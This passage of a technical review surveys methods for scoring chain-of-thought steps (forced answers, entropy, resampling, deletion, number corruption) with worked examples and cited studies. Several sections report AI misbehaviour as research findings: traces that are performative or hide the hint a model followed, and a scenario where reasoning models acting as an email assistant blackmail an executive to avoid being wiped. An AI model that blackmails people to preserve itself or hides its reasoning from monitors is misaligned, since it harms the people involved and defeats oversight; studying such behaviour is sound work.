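The rules can give very different results for the pens trace. If 8 euros is the model's most likely answer from the start, with probability 0.40, Zhai and colleagues would record a ratio of 75%, while Scalena and colleagues would exclude the trace. If 6 euros is slightly more likely until *s2*, both would say the necessary reasoning ends at *s2*, halfway through.

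Taking the first correct answer also makes early points more likely, because a single lucky guess ends the search. The results also depend on the model. Gemma's figures fall within the range that Zhai and colleagues report, and the two studies have no model in common. The studies' published averages can't separate these causes, but applying all the rules to the same traces could.

### Easy and hard questions

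Selection may also explain a disagreement about difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, where many questions mainly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond. They compared forced answers with the guesses of a monitor, a second language model that read the trace so far and named the answer, if any, that the trace was heading for. When forced answers are accurate long before the monitor can name the answer, the model has an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal. They call such reasoning performative.

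On MMLU-Redux, forced answers were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor's accuracy caught up later. In one history question, an internal measurement put DeepSeek-R1's confidence in its answer above 90% before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of both forced answers and the monitor started low and improved together.

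The paper summarises this as the average difference between the two rates of improvement, where zero means both improve at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed much less for GPT-OSS, at 0.334 and 0.185 respectively.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on difficulty, whereas Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. The two results are compatible because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that their models could answer without reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues saw the largest effect on those questions.

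The text of a trace may state the answer as early as the model commits to it, so an early answer doesn't by itself show that the trace is misleading. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measured how often models committed to an answer by the midpoint of a trace and how closely that commitment coincided with the answer's appearance in the text. Across 56 combinations of model and test, the two measures were almost uncorrelated (0.048).

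### Working inside the forced answer

The experiments differ in how strictly they keep the model from reasoning further in the forced answer. Boppana and colleagues allow one token, enough for the letter of a multiple-choice option. Zhai and colleagues allow 64 tokens inside a box that the prompt has already opened, as do Scalena and colleagues. That is enough for a short calculation, and Scalena and colleagues report that Gemma wrote "21+56-7=70" as an answer on AIME 2025.

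This matters most for the redundancy ratio, which depends on the complete answer. If the model can finish the arithmetic inside the box, it needs fewer steps before the cut. The commitment boundary depends on the first token, so later working in the box affects it less. Neither paper reports how often this happens. Even a one-token limit prevents only written work. In the pens example, a model that has read "4 groups of 3" may multiply 4 by 2 internally, which would explain why *s2* gains 0.30 before the product appears in the text.

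Interrupting the model can also distort the result. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) warns that asking for only the answer may make a model process the question differently. Boppana and colleagues saw signs of this in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. In the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, although the full traces went on to reach the final answer. Gains calculated from that half would be negative for steps that may have done no harm. Boppana and colleagues suspect that the interrupted models answered with whatever they were computing at the time.

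### Measuring uncertainty instead

Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, replaces the probability of one answer with the model's uncertainty over all of them. For a single-token answer, that uncertainty is the entropy used earlier for yes/no results, extended to every possible answer *a*:

*H_i* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log2 *p*(*a*)

The information gain of step *i* is *H_(i−1)* − *H_i*. For longer answers, Guo feeds in the correct answer one token at a time and averages the entropy over its tokens, which requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

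Entropy can credit the steps very differently from probability. Suppose the only alternative to 8 euros in the pens example is 6 euros. The entropy is then 0.97 bits before any reasoning and 0.97, 0.88, 0.14 and 0.08 bits after the four steps. The grouping in *s2* lowers it by 0.09 bits and the multiplication in *s3* by 0.74, although the two steps raised the answer's probability by almost equal amounts. This is because a model is nearly as uncertain at 70% as at 40%, but much less uncertain at 98%.

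Guo had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B solve competition problems and used a different model, Qwen3-8B, to measure the entropy. In chains that ended correctly, entropy fell steadily. In incorrect chains, it stayed flat or rose in the harder subjects, and in the easier ones it fell but remained higher than in correct chains. The probability that Qwen3-8B gave to the tokens of the correct answer did not distinguish correct chains from incorrect ones, and was often higher in the incorrect chains, which is odd if that probability is to be used as a score. This may come partly from the procedure, because the later tokens of a long answer are easy to predict once the earlier ones are given.

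Entropy has a serious drawback as a measure of contribution: it also falls when a model becomes more certain of a wrong answer. If a step cut the probability of the correct answer, 8 euros, from 0.40 to 0.02, entropy would fall by 0.83 bits, and this harmful step would score higher than any step in the original trace. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove that entropy can fall without the correct answer becoming more likely. They also tested 16 open-weight models on four sets of questions. Falling entropy was unreliably linked to progress toward the correct answer in models trained only to predict text. The link was closer after further training, though it could weaken on problems too hard for the model.

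### Stopping once the answer has settled

If the rest of a trace after the commitment boundary is unnecessary, a model could stop at the boundary and save tokens. But finding the boundary requires forcing an answer at every sentence and comparing these answers with the one from the complete trace. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to recognise when the current answer is the final one. On MATH-500, it would have skipped a median of 35% of the tokens for gpt-oss-20b, 48% for Qwen3 and 55% for Gemma.

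Those savings came with some loss of accuracy. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping the first time the probe reported a final answer saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five such reports in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The tradeoff was worse on ZebraLogic, where saving 6% of the tokens lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. Boppana and colleagues got better results with a probe on DeepSeek-R1, keeping 97% of the original accuracy while saving 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% on GPQA-Diamond.

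Simple rules based on agreement do worse. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) proposed stopping once a model's successive answers agree. Lorup tested a coarser version that stops after three matching forced answers taken 2,048 tokens apart. It cut Qwen3.5-9B's token use by 55% on the hard problems, but accuracy fell by 9.2 points. On the more varied set, it cut token use by 44% and accuracy by 2.4 points. Stopping each trace exactly where its answer settled would have cut token use on the hard problems by 56% without changing any answers.

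The difference arises because models often repeat an answer several times and then revise it. In a more extreme case, Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended in the same number. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate result before the final calculation. A check can be called redundant only after it has changed nothing, since nobody can tell beforehand which checks will find an error.

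### Steps that prepare for later ones

The most important weakness of forced answers as a measure of contribution is that they can undercount the steps before the answer appears. Suppose a weaker model reads "12 pens make 4 groups of 3" but can't multiply 4 by 2 without writing it down. Its forced-answer score stays at 0.40 after *s2* and rises to 0.98 after *s3*. The grouping's measured contribution is now 0 and the multiplication's is 0.58, although the multiplication uses the 4 that the grouping supplied. The text is identical to the original trace, so the change in scores comes only from the model's weaker ability to work silently.

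Zhai and colleagues describe a real trace of this kind, a 45-step conversion between number bases. Each step adds a substitution that the solution needs, and the forced answer is wrong after every step except the last. The redundancy ratio is correctly 0%, because the model needed the whole trace. But crediting each step with the change in whether the forced answer is correct would give all the credit to the last step and none to the 44 before it.

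An experiment by Scalena and colleagues suggests that this happens often. They altered a share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, adding or subtracting between 1 and 5. In one condition, they cut the trace off after the boundary sentence and altered numbers in the part that remained. In the other, they kept the whole trace and altered only numbers after the boundary sentence.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, alterations up to the boundary | Answer unchanged, alterations after the boundary |
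|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Most sentences before the boundary produced very little gain, yet wrong numbers in that part of the trace often changed the answer. This is good evidence that a step can matter even when its gain is small. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from the sentences before the boundary, because the alterations could also change the boundary sentence, which may contain the answer itself.

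The comparison is also biased towards making the text after the boundary look unimportant. When Scalena and colleagues altered that text, the model still had the earlier reasoning intact, but when they altered the earlier text, they had removed everything that might have corrected the errors. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. The paper calls the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. The model could reach its answer without those steps, but errors in them could still change the answer.

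## Letting the model continue many times from each step

Resampling, which means drawing many rollouts from each prefix, avoids the main weakness of forced answers. It can credit a step that only prepares for later ones, because the model can continue reasoning from that step before it answers.

The value of a prefix is the probability that a rollout from it ends in the answer of interest, and

advantage of step *i* = value after step *i* − value before step *i*

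If *k* of *n* rollouts reach the answer, the estimated value is *k*/*n*. For example, the step that uncovered the sign error in the geometry problem from Du and colleagues has an estimated advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

The pens trace looks very different under this measure.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Forced-answer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s1* | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
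| *s2* | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| *s3* | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| *s4* | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

The advantages add up to 0.03, compared with 0.59 for the forced-answer gains. The steps get almost no credit because the model would have reached 8 anyway. The same four sentences could have much larger advantages if they came from a model that solved the problem in only a quarter of its runs.

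### Necessary steps that earn nothing

The value before a step is an average over everything the model might write next, including the step it did write. This is why a logically necessary step can have an advantage of zero, as in the logical-expression example from Du and colleagues. Suppose the model has to evaluate "(A or B) and C", where B and C are true. In 999 runs out of 1,000, it writes that "A or B" is true and gets the right answer. In the other run, it writes that "A or B" is false and gets the wrong answer. The value is 0.999 before the correct line and 1 after it, so the line has an advantage of only 0.001, even though the only alternative leads to a wrong answer.

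Comparing the step only with the other steps the model might have written gives a different number. Du and colleagues prove that

advantage over the other possible steps = advantage / (1 − *π*)

where *π* is the probability that the model writes this step. In the example, that is 0.001 / 0.001 = 1, the highest possible score. They call this the leave-one-out advantage, although another step takes the place of the missing one. They did not measure it, because someone would first have to decide which steps count as different. "A or B holds" is a different string from "A or B is true" but hardly a different step.

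Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about long multiplications in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. A model may be unable to answer without a multiplication, yet the value doesn't change at that step because the model performs it correctly every time.

### Insights, tangents and lucky guesses

Bachmann and colleagues at Apple used 128 rollouts per prefix to plot how the chance of a correct answer changed along traces on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems. They tested six models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and analyzed only correct traces on questions that the model sometimes got wrong. Depending on the model, 36–62% of these traces contained an "insight", a sharp rise in that chance over a few tokens, and 5–41% contained a "tangent", a sharp fall. The chance rose steadily in only 15–45% of the traces.

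Some of the rises came at surprising steps. One problem asks how long a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters set up two equations and solved them for the walking speed, which raised its chance of success only slightly. Most of the increase came when it used the speed to find the length of the stop and then added up the times. A person would find that part easy, but advantage measures what is difficult for a particular model.

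This method also can't distinguish insight from a lucky guess. In another trace, the value stayed flat through almost all the reasoning, until the model wrote 80 as its answer and said that its reasoning didn't support it. The answer was correct, so the guess got nearly all the credit. Very late rises like this appeared in 14% of correct traces from one of the six models and 20% from another. Someone has to read the text to find out which rises come from guesses.

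The irregular curves are consistent with a theorem in the same paper, which states that the average value over correct traces never falls from one token to the next. The theorem concerns only the average, which rises because incorrect traces are left out. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two next steps, one leading to success 90% of the time and the other 10%. The value beforehand is 0.5, and the two advantages, +0.4 and −0.4, average zero. But nine out of ten successful traces contain the better step, so their average value after it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A researcher who studied only successful traces would find an average advantage of 0.32 at a point where the model had chosen at random. The same selection occurs when a study tracks whichever answer each trace ended with.

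### Planning sentences and calculations

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling in *Thought Anchors* to study which kinds of sentence matter. They chose ten competition problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, solved in 25–75% of attempts, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The team drew 100 rollouts for each sentence in these 20 traces, which averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

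They compared whole distributions of answers instead of the probability of one answer. If *p*(*a*) is the share of rollouts that end in answer *a* when the model resumes just before a sentence, and *q*(*a*) is the share when it resumes just after, then

KL divergence = Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*))

This is zero if the sentence leaves the distribution unchanged and grows as the two distributions move apart.

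A model that resumes just before a sentence often writes the same sentence again, and such a rollout shows little about what would happen without that sentence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore used a second model to compare the meanings of the old and new sentences, and kept only the rollouts with below-median similarity. They call the result counterfactual importance. It is close to the comparison that Du and colleagues defined but did not test.

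Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had higher counterfactual importance than those that recalled facts or calculated. A second reasoning model, with 8 billion parameters, gave a similar ranking. When the team used forced answers on the same traces, calculations ranked highest.

One problem, which asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has, shows how this reversal arises. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first proposed 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct answer fell until sentence 13, in which the model suggested converting the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer early doesn't reveal this sentence's importance, because the sentence calculates nothing. The multiplications that follow give the model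 what it needs to answer, but it carries them out in nearly every rollout once it has decided on the conversion.

The ranking is less certain for calculations than for plans. When the model resumed just before a calculation, it usually wrote a similar one, so few rollouts passed the filter. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain.

They also looked for measures that require less computation in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Some attention components, which they call receiver heads, focus on a few earlier sentences. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have larger effects on later sentences in the resampling experiment, but the rank correlation was only 0.22. They also blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions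 for later sentences changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.20 with the resampling results, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects. But a rank correlation of 0.2 corresponds to only about 4% of the variation in ranks, far too little for attention to replace resampling. The correlations also concern effects on later sentences, not on the final answer.

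### Objections to KL divergence

Du and colleagues prefer advantage partly because KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a step made an answer more or less likely. In the pens example, suppose two wrong answers share the remaining probability equally. A step that raised the probability of 8 euros from 0.50 to 0.80 would have a divergence of 0.32 bits, and a step that lowered it from 0.80 to 0.50 would have a divergence of 0.28 bits.

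KL divergence can also respond to changes among answers other than the one of interest. Suppose the probability of 8 euros stays at 0.50 while that of 6 euros rises from 0.25 to 0.49 and that of 24 euros falls from 0.25 to 0.01. The divergence is 0.92 bits, nearly three times the score of the helpful step.

Their remaining objection is that the filter for different meanings leaves almost no rollouts when the model is nearly certain what to write next. This is serious for easy problems. It matters less for the ones Bogdan and colleagues chose, which the model often got wrong, but it still affects the calculations. KL divergence is more useful when there is no single answer of interest. For example, in a decision with several possible outcomes, a step might turn one kind of refusal into another, and the advantage for any third outcome would not show that change.

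### Ideas that come back

Filtering the next sentence doesn't stop the model from returning to the same idea later. Without *s2*, the model might begin with the price of a single pen and mention the four groups two sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address this by resampling repeatedly. They resume just before a sentence and find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the original. If it is similar enough, they resume just before that one, and repeat this until the idea no longer returns. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds this takes. They then recalculate importance using only rollouts in which the idea never returns.

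They tried this on a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive will wipe it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. They took 20 traces from each of four reasoning models, all ending in blackmail. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly affected the outcome, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.001–0.003. Plans were harder to remove and had larger effects. All types of sentence had looked about equally important under the earlier measure.

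The result for plans needs some caution because the measure selects rollouts by what happens later in them. A rollout that ends in blackmail will nearly always contain a plan for it, so keeping only the rollouts without a plan removes most of the blackmail, whether or not the original sentence caused any. The same bias would tend to exaggerate the importance of sentences about survival, so the finding that they matter little is more convincing.

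### Sentences the model would not have written

Many earlier experiments tested a trace by inserting sentences that a researcher had written. Macar and colleagues compared such sentences with ones the model produced itself. They tried to discourage blackmail by adding, for instance, a sentence that expressed doubt or an ethical concern. In one condition, they wrote the sentence by hand or took it from another trace. In the other, they sampled many continuations at the same point and chose a sentence with the intended meaning.

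Handwritten and borrowed sentences had small, inconsistent effects on the blackmail rate. Sentences from the model's own continuations had larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. In their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Macar and colleagues suggest that a foreign sentence triggers the model's error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it. For example, after the handwritten line "Actually, I'm not sure about this", one model continued with its plan.

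Wording may explain part of the difference, because a sentence that the model produces in context can be more specific than a stock phrase, and the experiment didn't hold content constant. The pattern was also weaker in mathematics, where 32.3% of the model's own sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 9.2% of handwritten ones. The model's own sentences still scored slightly higher on the paper's scale of average effect. Handwritten edits may therefore be a better test in mathematics than in the blackmail scenario.

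### Telling real changes from noise

Chance alone makes estimated values differ. The standard error of an estimate is √(*V*(1 − *V*)/*n*), where *V* is the true value. With 50 rollouts at even odds, that is about 0.07, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.10. A step with a measured advantage of 0.1 may well have none. Detecting a true change of 0.1 in 80% of cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes

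*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 392

rollouts on each side of the step. With only 50, the change has to be about 0.28 before the test can detect it that reliably. Errors are smaller near certainty, but so are the changes. Confirming that *s2* raises the value from 0.96 to 0.97 would take about 5,300 rollouts from each prefix. VinePPO manages with nine because training averages the errors over many steps, which doesn't help anyone who wants to know about a single step.

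The measured effects of neighbouring steps also share an error. If chance makes the estimate after step 5 too low, step 5 looks harmful and step 6 looks helpful. Such mistakes add up in a long trace, where testing 300 steps that had no effect would produce about 15 false alarms at the 5% level.

Du and colleagues deal with this by pooling neighbouring prefixes. They assume that the value stays level for a while and then jumps. Their algorithm finds the jumps that best fit the counts, with a penalty for each additional jump. A level stretch of 25 steps then supplies 1,250 rollouts instead of 50. They call a step consequential if the jump has at least a 95% probability of being larger than 0.1, and if the jump can be located at exactly that step from the data. The algorithm found 17,310 jumps in the models' chances of reaching their own final answers, and 7,563 met both conditions.

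To check the method, they split each set of 50 rollouts in half. Of the steps they selected using one half, 97–99% met the conditions again in the other half, compared with 10–36% when they tested each step separately.

### How few steps change the odds

In Qwen3-1.7B, about 2% of steps were consequential with thinking mode off, and about 0.5% with it on. Traces on harder problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while many traces on easy problems contained none.

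These percentages cover only large, sudden changes. In simulations, the method missed about half of all jumps of 0.15 and about a quarter of jumps of 0.2. It almost never selected a step when every step changed the value by 0.05, even though such changes can add up. When the value climbs gradually, the method often makes the opposite error and assigns the whole change to a single step. Du and colleagues found signs of such climbs in up to 13% of thinking-mode traces. So the other 98% of steps may include many that help a little, as well as steps like the logical one that the answer requires.

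Du and colleagues' results agree only partly with the ranking in *Thought Anchors*. In correct traces, expressions of doubt were again among the steps that most often affected the answer, but in thinking mode, calculations were too. The two studies used different models and scores. Du and colleagues also split traces at blank lines rather than between sentences, so one step may contain both a plan and the calculation that carries it out.

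Changes in value can also be spread over a whole trace. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, added each trace one sentence at a time, and let the model continue from each point. The share of rollouts that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually rather than jumping at a single sentence.

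Du and colleagues left their hint in the prompt. They asked Qwen3-1.7B for moral judgements on 100 anecdotes, with and without a line giving an expert's opinion. Without the line, 58% of traces had at least one consequential step, compared with 15% with it. In an example they show, the value was close to 1 from the beginning. The two results are consistent, because a hint that stays in the prompt influences every rollout from the start, while a copied trace carries only the influence already in its text.

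### Better odds before the first step

Du and colleagues also sorted traces by how the chance of a correct answer changed along the trace. They call the chance high if it is confidently above 0.5, which requires at least 32 of 50 rollouts to be correct. In some traces the chance was high throughout, and in some it was never high. In the rest, it rose gradually, rose suddenly, dipped and recovered, or became high but did not stay high.

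Turning on thinking mode in Qwen3-1.7B raised the share of traces that were high throughout from 24% to 61%. With thinking mode off, going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters raised it from 25% to 39%. In both cases, almost all of the increase came from a fall in traces that were never high. The paper concludes that scale and thinking mode help mainly by effectively solving more problems before the response begins, and that they add few mid-trace recoveries.

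A trace can count as "effectively solved" even if the model still needs to reason, because the value before the first step already includes the benefit of all the reasoning the model is about to write. In the pens example, that value is 0.96, compared with 0.40 for an immediate answer. A high starting value therefore shows that the model's reasoning is reliable, but doesn't show whether the model could do without it. A trace that rises from 0.70 to 1.00 also counts as high throughout. The 61% may be too high because the thinking-mode results leave out traces of more than 600 steps, which probably come from harder problems.

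Wrong answers developed differently. The eventual wrong answer was already likely at the first step in only 1–3% of incorrect traces from models without thinking mode, and in 12.4% of those from the thinking model. The chance of the wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of the thinking model's incorrect traces and suddenly in 24%. In the models without thinking mode, sudden rises were more common. This suggests that looking for the one step where the reasoning went wrong will often fail for long traces.

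### The cost of rollouts

An average trace in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Running 100 rollouts per sentence therefore takes 14,400 rollouts. Each rollout generates roughly 2,100 tokens, since on average about half of the trace is left, so the total for one trace is about 30 million tokens. With 392 rollouts per sentence, it would be nearly 120 million.

The number of tokens generated grows with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more prefixes and the rollouts from them are longer too. At 100 rollouts per sentence, resampling a 20,000-token trace would require generating about 680 million tokens. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation as the main limitation of their approach, and *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which proposes a different method, criticises resampling for the same reason.

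Resampling at every token takes even more compute. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed it to find single tokens that change the outcome. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated 1.77 billion tokens to study 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, resampling one at every token and the other at every sentence. They found that most of the small movements in such curves are sampling noise. With 1,000 rollouts per position, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks. The noise was almost exactly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many.

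Neighbouring positions mostly give the same information, so Bigelow and colleagues smooth the estimates between forks. They report that this makes resampling about 15 times as efficient in the level stretches, and about four times as efficient when it must locate the forks as accurately as before. But smoothing slightly worsened the estimates around the largest forks, which are often of most interest. Resampling only every 16 tokens missed forks altogether.

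Another way to save rollouts is to spread them over many traces. Macar and colleagues did this when they asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 traces, drew one rollout from each sentence, and averaged the effects of similar sentences. On one résumé, reminders that the question was only whether to interview raised the chance of a "yes" by 4.9 percentage points, and suggestions that the candidate was too senior lowered it by 2.7 points. This method can detect far smaller effects than 50 rollouts on one trace could, but it measures the average effect of a kind of sentence rather than the effect of one sentence in one trace.

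Researchers could also have a smaller model write the rollouts. Du and colleagues criticise Math-Shepherd, an earlier method for labelling steps, for using a different model to write rollouts, because the same prefix can have a different value for each model. Results from Bachmann and colleagues support this objection. When they gave Qwen3-0.6B the first 20% of a trace by a much larger model, it solved problems it had previously failed. A prefix can determine whether a weaker model solves a problem even if it hardly changes the odds for the model that wrote it.

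## Deleting or altering a step while keeping the rest

Resampling replaces everything the model wrote after the point under study. Researchers can instead change only one step to find out whether a finished trace depends on it. Leave-one-out deletion removes the step and keeps the exact wording of the others. Corruption changes something in the step, usually a number. Suppression leaves the text unchanged and interferes with the model, for example by blocking its attention to the step or training it not to write the step.

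Many experiments that delete or alter a step do not keep all the other steps. In some, the model must answer immediately after the altered step, so the later steps are missing. In others, the model writes a new ending.

Every step of the pens trace looks dispensable if someone deletes it from the complete trace, keeps the later steps, and measures the forced answer.

| Deleted | Steps left | Probability of 8 | Drop from 0.99 |
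|---|---|---|---|
| *s1* | *s2*, *s3*, *s4* | 0.99 | 0 |
| *s2* | *s1*, *s3*, *s4* | 0.99 | 0 |
| *s3* | *s1*, *s2*, *s4* | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| *s4* | *s1*, *s2*, *s3* | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| *s3* and *s4* | *s1*, *s2* | 0.70 | 0.29 |

No single deletion changes the probability much because *s3* and *s4* each state the result. Deleting both lowers it by 0.29. The four single drops add up to only 0.02, although the whole trace raised the probability by 0.59. A score near zero therefore means that deleting the step has little effect while the others remain. One way to deal with this redundancy is to use Shapley values, which average a step's effect over many combinations of other steps.

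Zhai and colleagues call a step critical if deleting it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Across their four models, 125 of 3,042 steps (4.1%) were critical on grade-school problems and 80 of 8,507 (0.9%) on competition problems. They conclude that more than 90% of steps are individually dispensable, but this doesn't mean that a trace could lose 90% of its steps at once.

Another of their experiments suggests why so few deletions matter. The last 5% of a trace from the competition problems was enough on its own to recover the correct answer every time for QwQ-32B and at least 96% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. After most deletions, the trace probably still contained the answer, so the model could copy it.

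### Effects on later steps

Deleting a step can change how the reasoning continues without changing the final answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* proposes AttriCoT, a method for measuring these effects. It divides the question and the trace into units and removes one unit at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token in the remaining text, without generating anything new. One pass shows how the removal affects all the later units, so the number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of units.

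AttriCoT then fits a linear model for each later unit *t*:

average log-probability of the tokens in unit *t* = *γ_t* + Σ *β_jt* × (1 if earlier unit *j* is present, 0 if it is missing)

The coefficient *β_jt* is the importance of unit *j* for unit *t*. If the tokens of *s3* have an average log-probability of −0.2 with *s2* present and −0.9 without it, the importance of *s2* for *s3* is 0.7.

If each removal takes out one unit and the fit has no extra penalty, each coefficient equals the measured drop. The linear model adds information only when some removals involve several units. A version that also removed random pairs needed twice as many readings and improved the results by less than 2%. The gain may have been small partly because a linear model can't represent redundancy. From the single deletions in the pens table, it would predict a drop of 0.02 for removing *s3* and *s4* together,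 but the actual drop is 0.29. The paper lists the limits of linear equations and of single removals as weaknesses.

The researchers tested AttriCoT with perturbation curves. They ranked the earlier units by importance to a later unit, removed the top one, then the top two, and so on up to the top 20%, and recorded how far the later unit's log-probability fell. A good ranking produces a large fall early, and so a large area under the curve.

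The tests of AttriCoT covered four open-weight models and five sets of questions. On grade-school mathematics, AttriCoT's areas were 3–19% larger than those of the strongest version of the attention-masking method from *Thought Anchors*, and at least 41% larger than those from asking a language model to rank the units. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, the areas for AttriCoT and attention masking were within 4% of each other.

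The test favours AttriCoT because the curve measures the same kind of fall that AttriCoT uses to rank units. Its top-ranked unit is the one that caused the largest fall when removed alone. The scores can also reflect wording instead of reasoning. If a sentence introduces a variable called *x*, removing that sentence makes every later *x* more surprising to the model, even if the model could have solved the problem without naming the variable.

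### Changing the numbers

A redundant step can still matter if the steps around it are unreliable. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use this idea to separate steps that influence the answer from "decorative" ones. They randomly shift the numbers in a sentence by 1, 2 or 3 in either direction and measure the effect twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps shifted too.

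Let *C* be the earlier steps and *s* the step under study, with *C′* and *s′* as their altered versions. Let *y* be the model's answer after its full trace. Then

necessity effect = *P*(*y* | *C*, *s*) − *P*(*y* | *C*, *s′*)

sufficiency effect = *P*(*y* | *C′*, *s*) − *P*(*y* | *C′*, *s′*)

true-thinking score = (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|) / 2

Suppose that after *s1*, *s2* and *s3*, the forced answer is 8 with probability 0.99 if the check in *s4* is correct and 0.97 if its numbers are wrong. Suppose these probabilities are 0.60 and 0.10 after altered versions of the first three steps. The score of *s4* is the average of the two differences, (0.02 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.26, whereas leave-one-out deletion gave it only 0.01.

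Zhao and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models with between 1.5 billion and about a trillion parameters. The share of steps that count as causal depends heavily on the cutoff. On the MATH problems, they classed steps that scored 0.005 or less as having minimal influence, which covered nearly 60% of steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. But few steps had a large effect. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, with 6.4% of steps above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

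The cutoff of 0.005 may be too low. In a separate experiment on one model's activations, steps that scored below 0.03 were hardly distinguishable from steps that scored zero.

The score can also be too low for a step that only prepares for later ones. As with other forced answers, the model must answer immediately after the altered step, when the preparation may not have had any effect yet. Later steps did score higher on average, which is consistent with this undercounting. Zhao and colleagues also delete steps that contain no numbers to shift, so the scores for plans and calculations come from different interventions. Because the formula uses absolute values, a harmful step can score as high as a helpful one.

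### Errors the model can still correct

When the model continues writing after an altered step, the experiment also tests how well the model recovers from the change. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, had 13 models finish solutions to grade-school problems after giving them the opening steps. They used 100 problems for each of five kinds of change, and compared each model's accuracy after the altered opening with its accuracy after the correct one. The smallest model had 3 billion parameters, and the largest with a published size had 685 billion.

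| Change | How it might look in the pens trace | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | "4 × 2 = 9" | 50–60% in small models, much less in large ones |
| Different unit | "4 × 2 euros = 800 cents" | More than 5% even in mid-sized models |
| Missing steps | A request for the answer straight after *s2* | About 10% in small models, slightly less in larger ones |
| False claim credited to the problem's author | "The problem author thinks 4 × 2 = 11" | About 10% in small models, slightly less in larger ones |
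| Irrelevant additions | "Blue pens are the most popular" | 0–6%, even in the smallest models |

The false claim probably did less damage than the wrong calculation because the correct equation stayed in the text beside it. The differences between the milder changes are less certain, since a loss of 5% is only about five problems.

The result for wrong calculations has two possible explanations. A large model might keep its accuracy because it makes little use of the opening steps and solves the problem from the question, or because it detects the error in the calculation and corrects it. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but the model uses the step only in the second.

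Long reasoning doesn't guarantee recovery from a bad first step. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied two reasoning models on AIME problems, counting everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. In unaltered traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the model, forced to answer right after the first step, answered incorrectly. Part of this gap could arise because hard problems cause errors both early and late, but it remained between 33% and 43% when the researchers grouped problems by difficulty.

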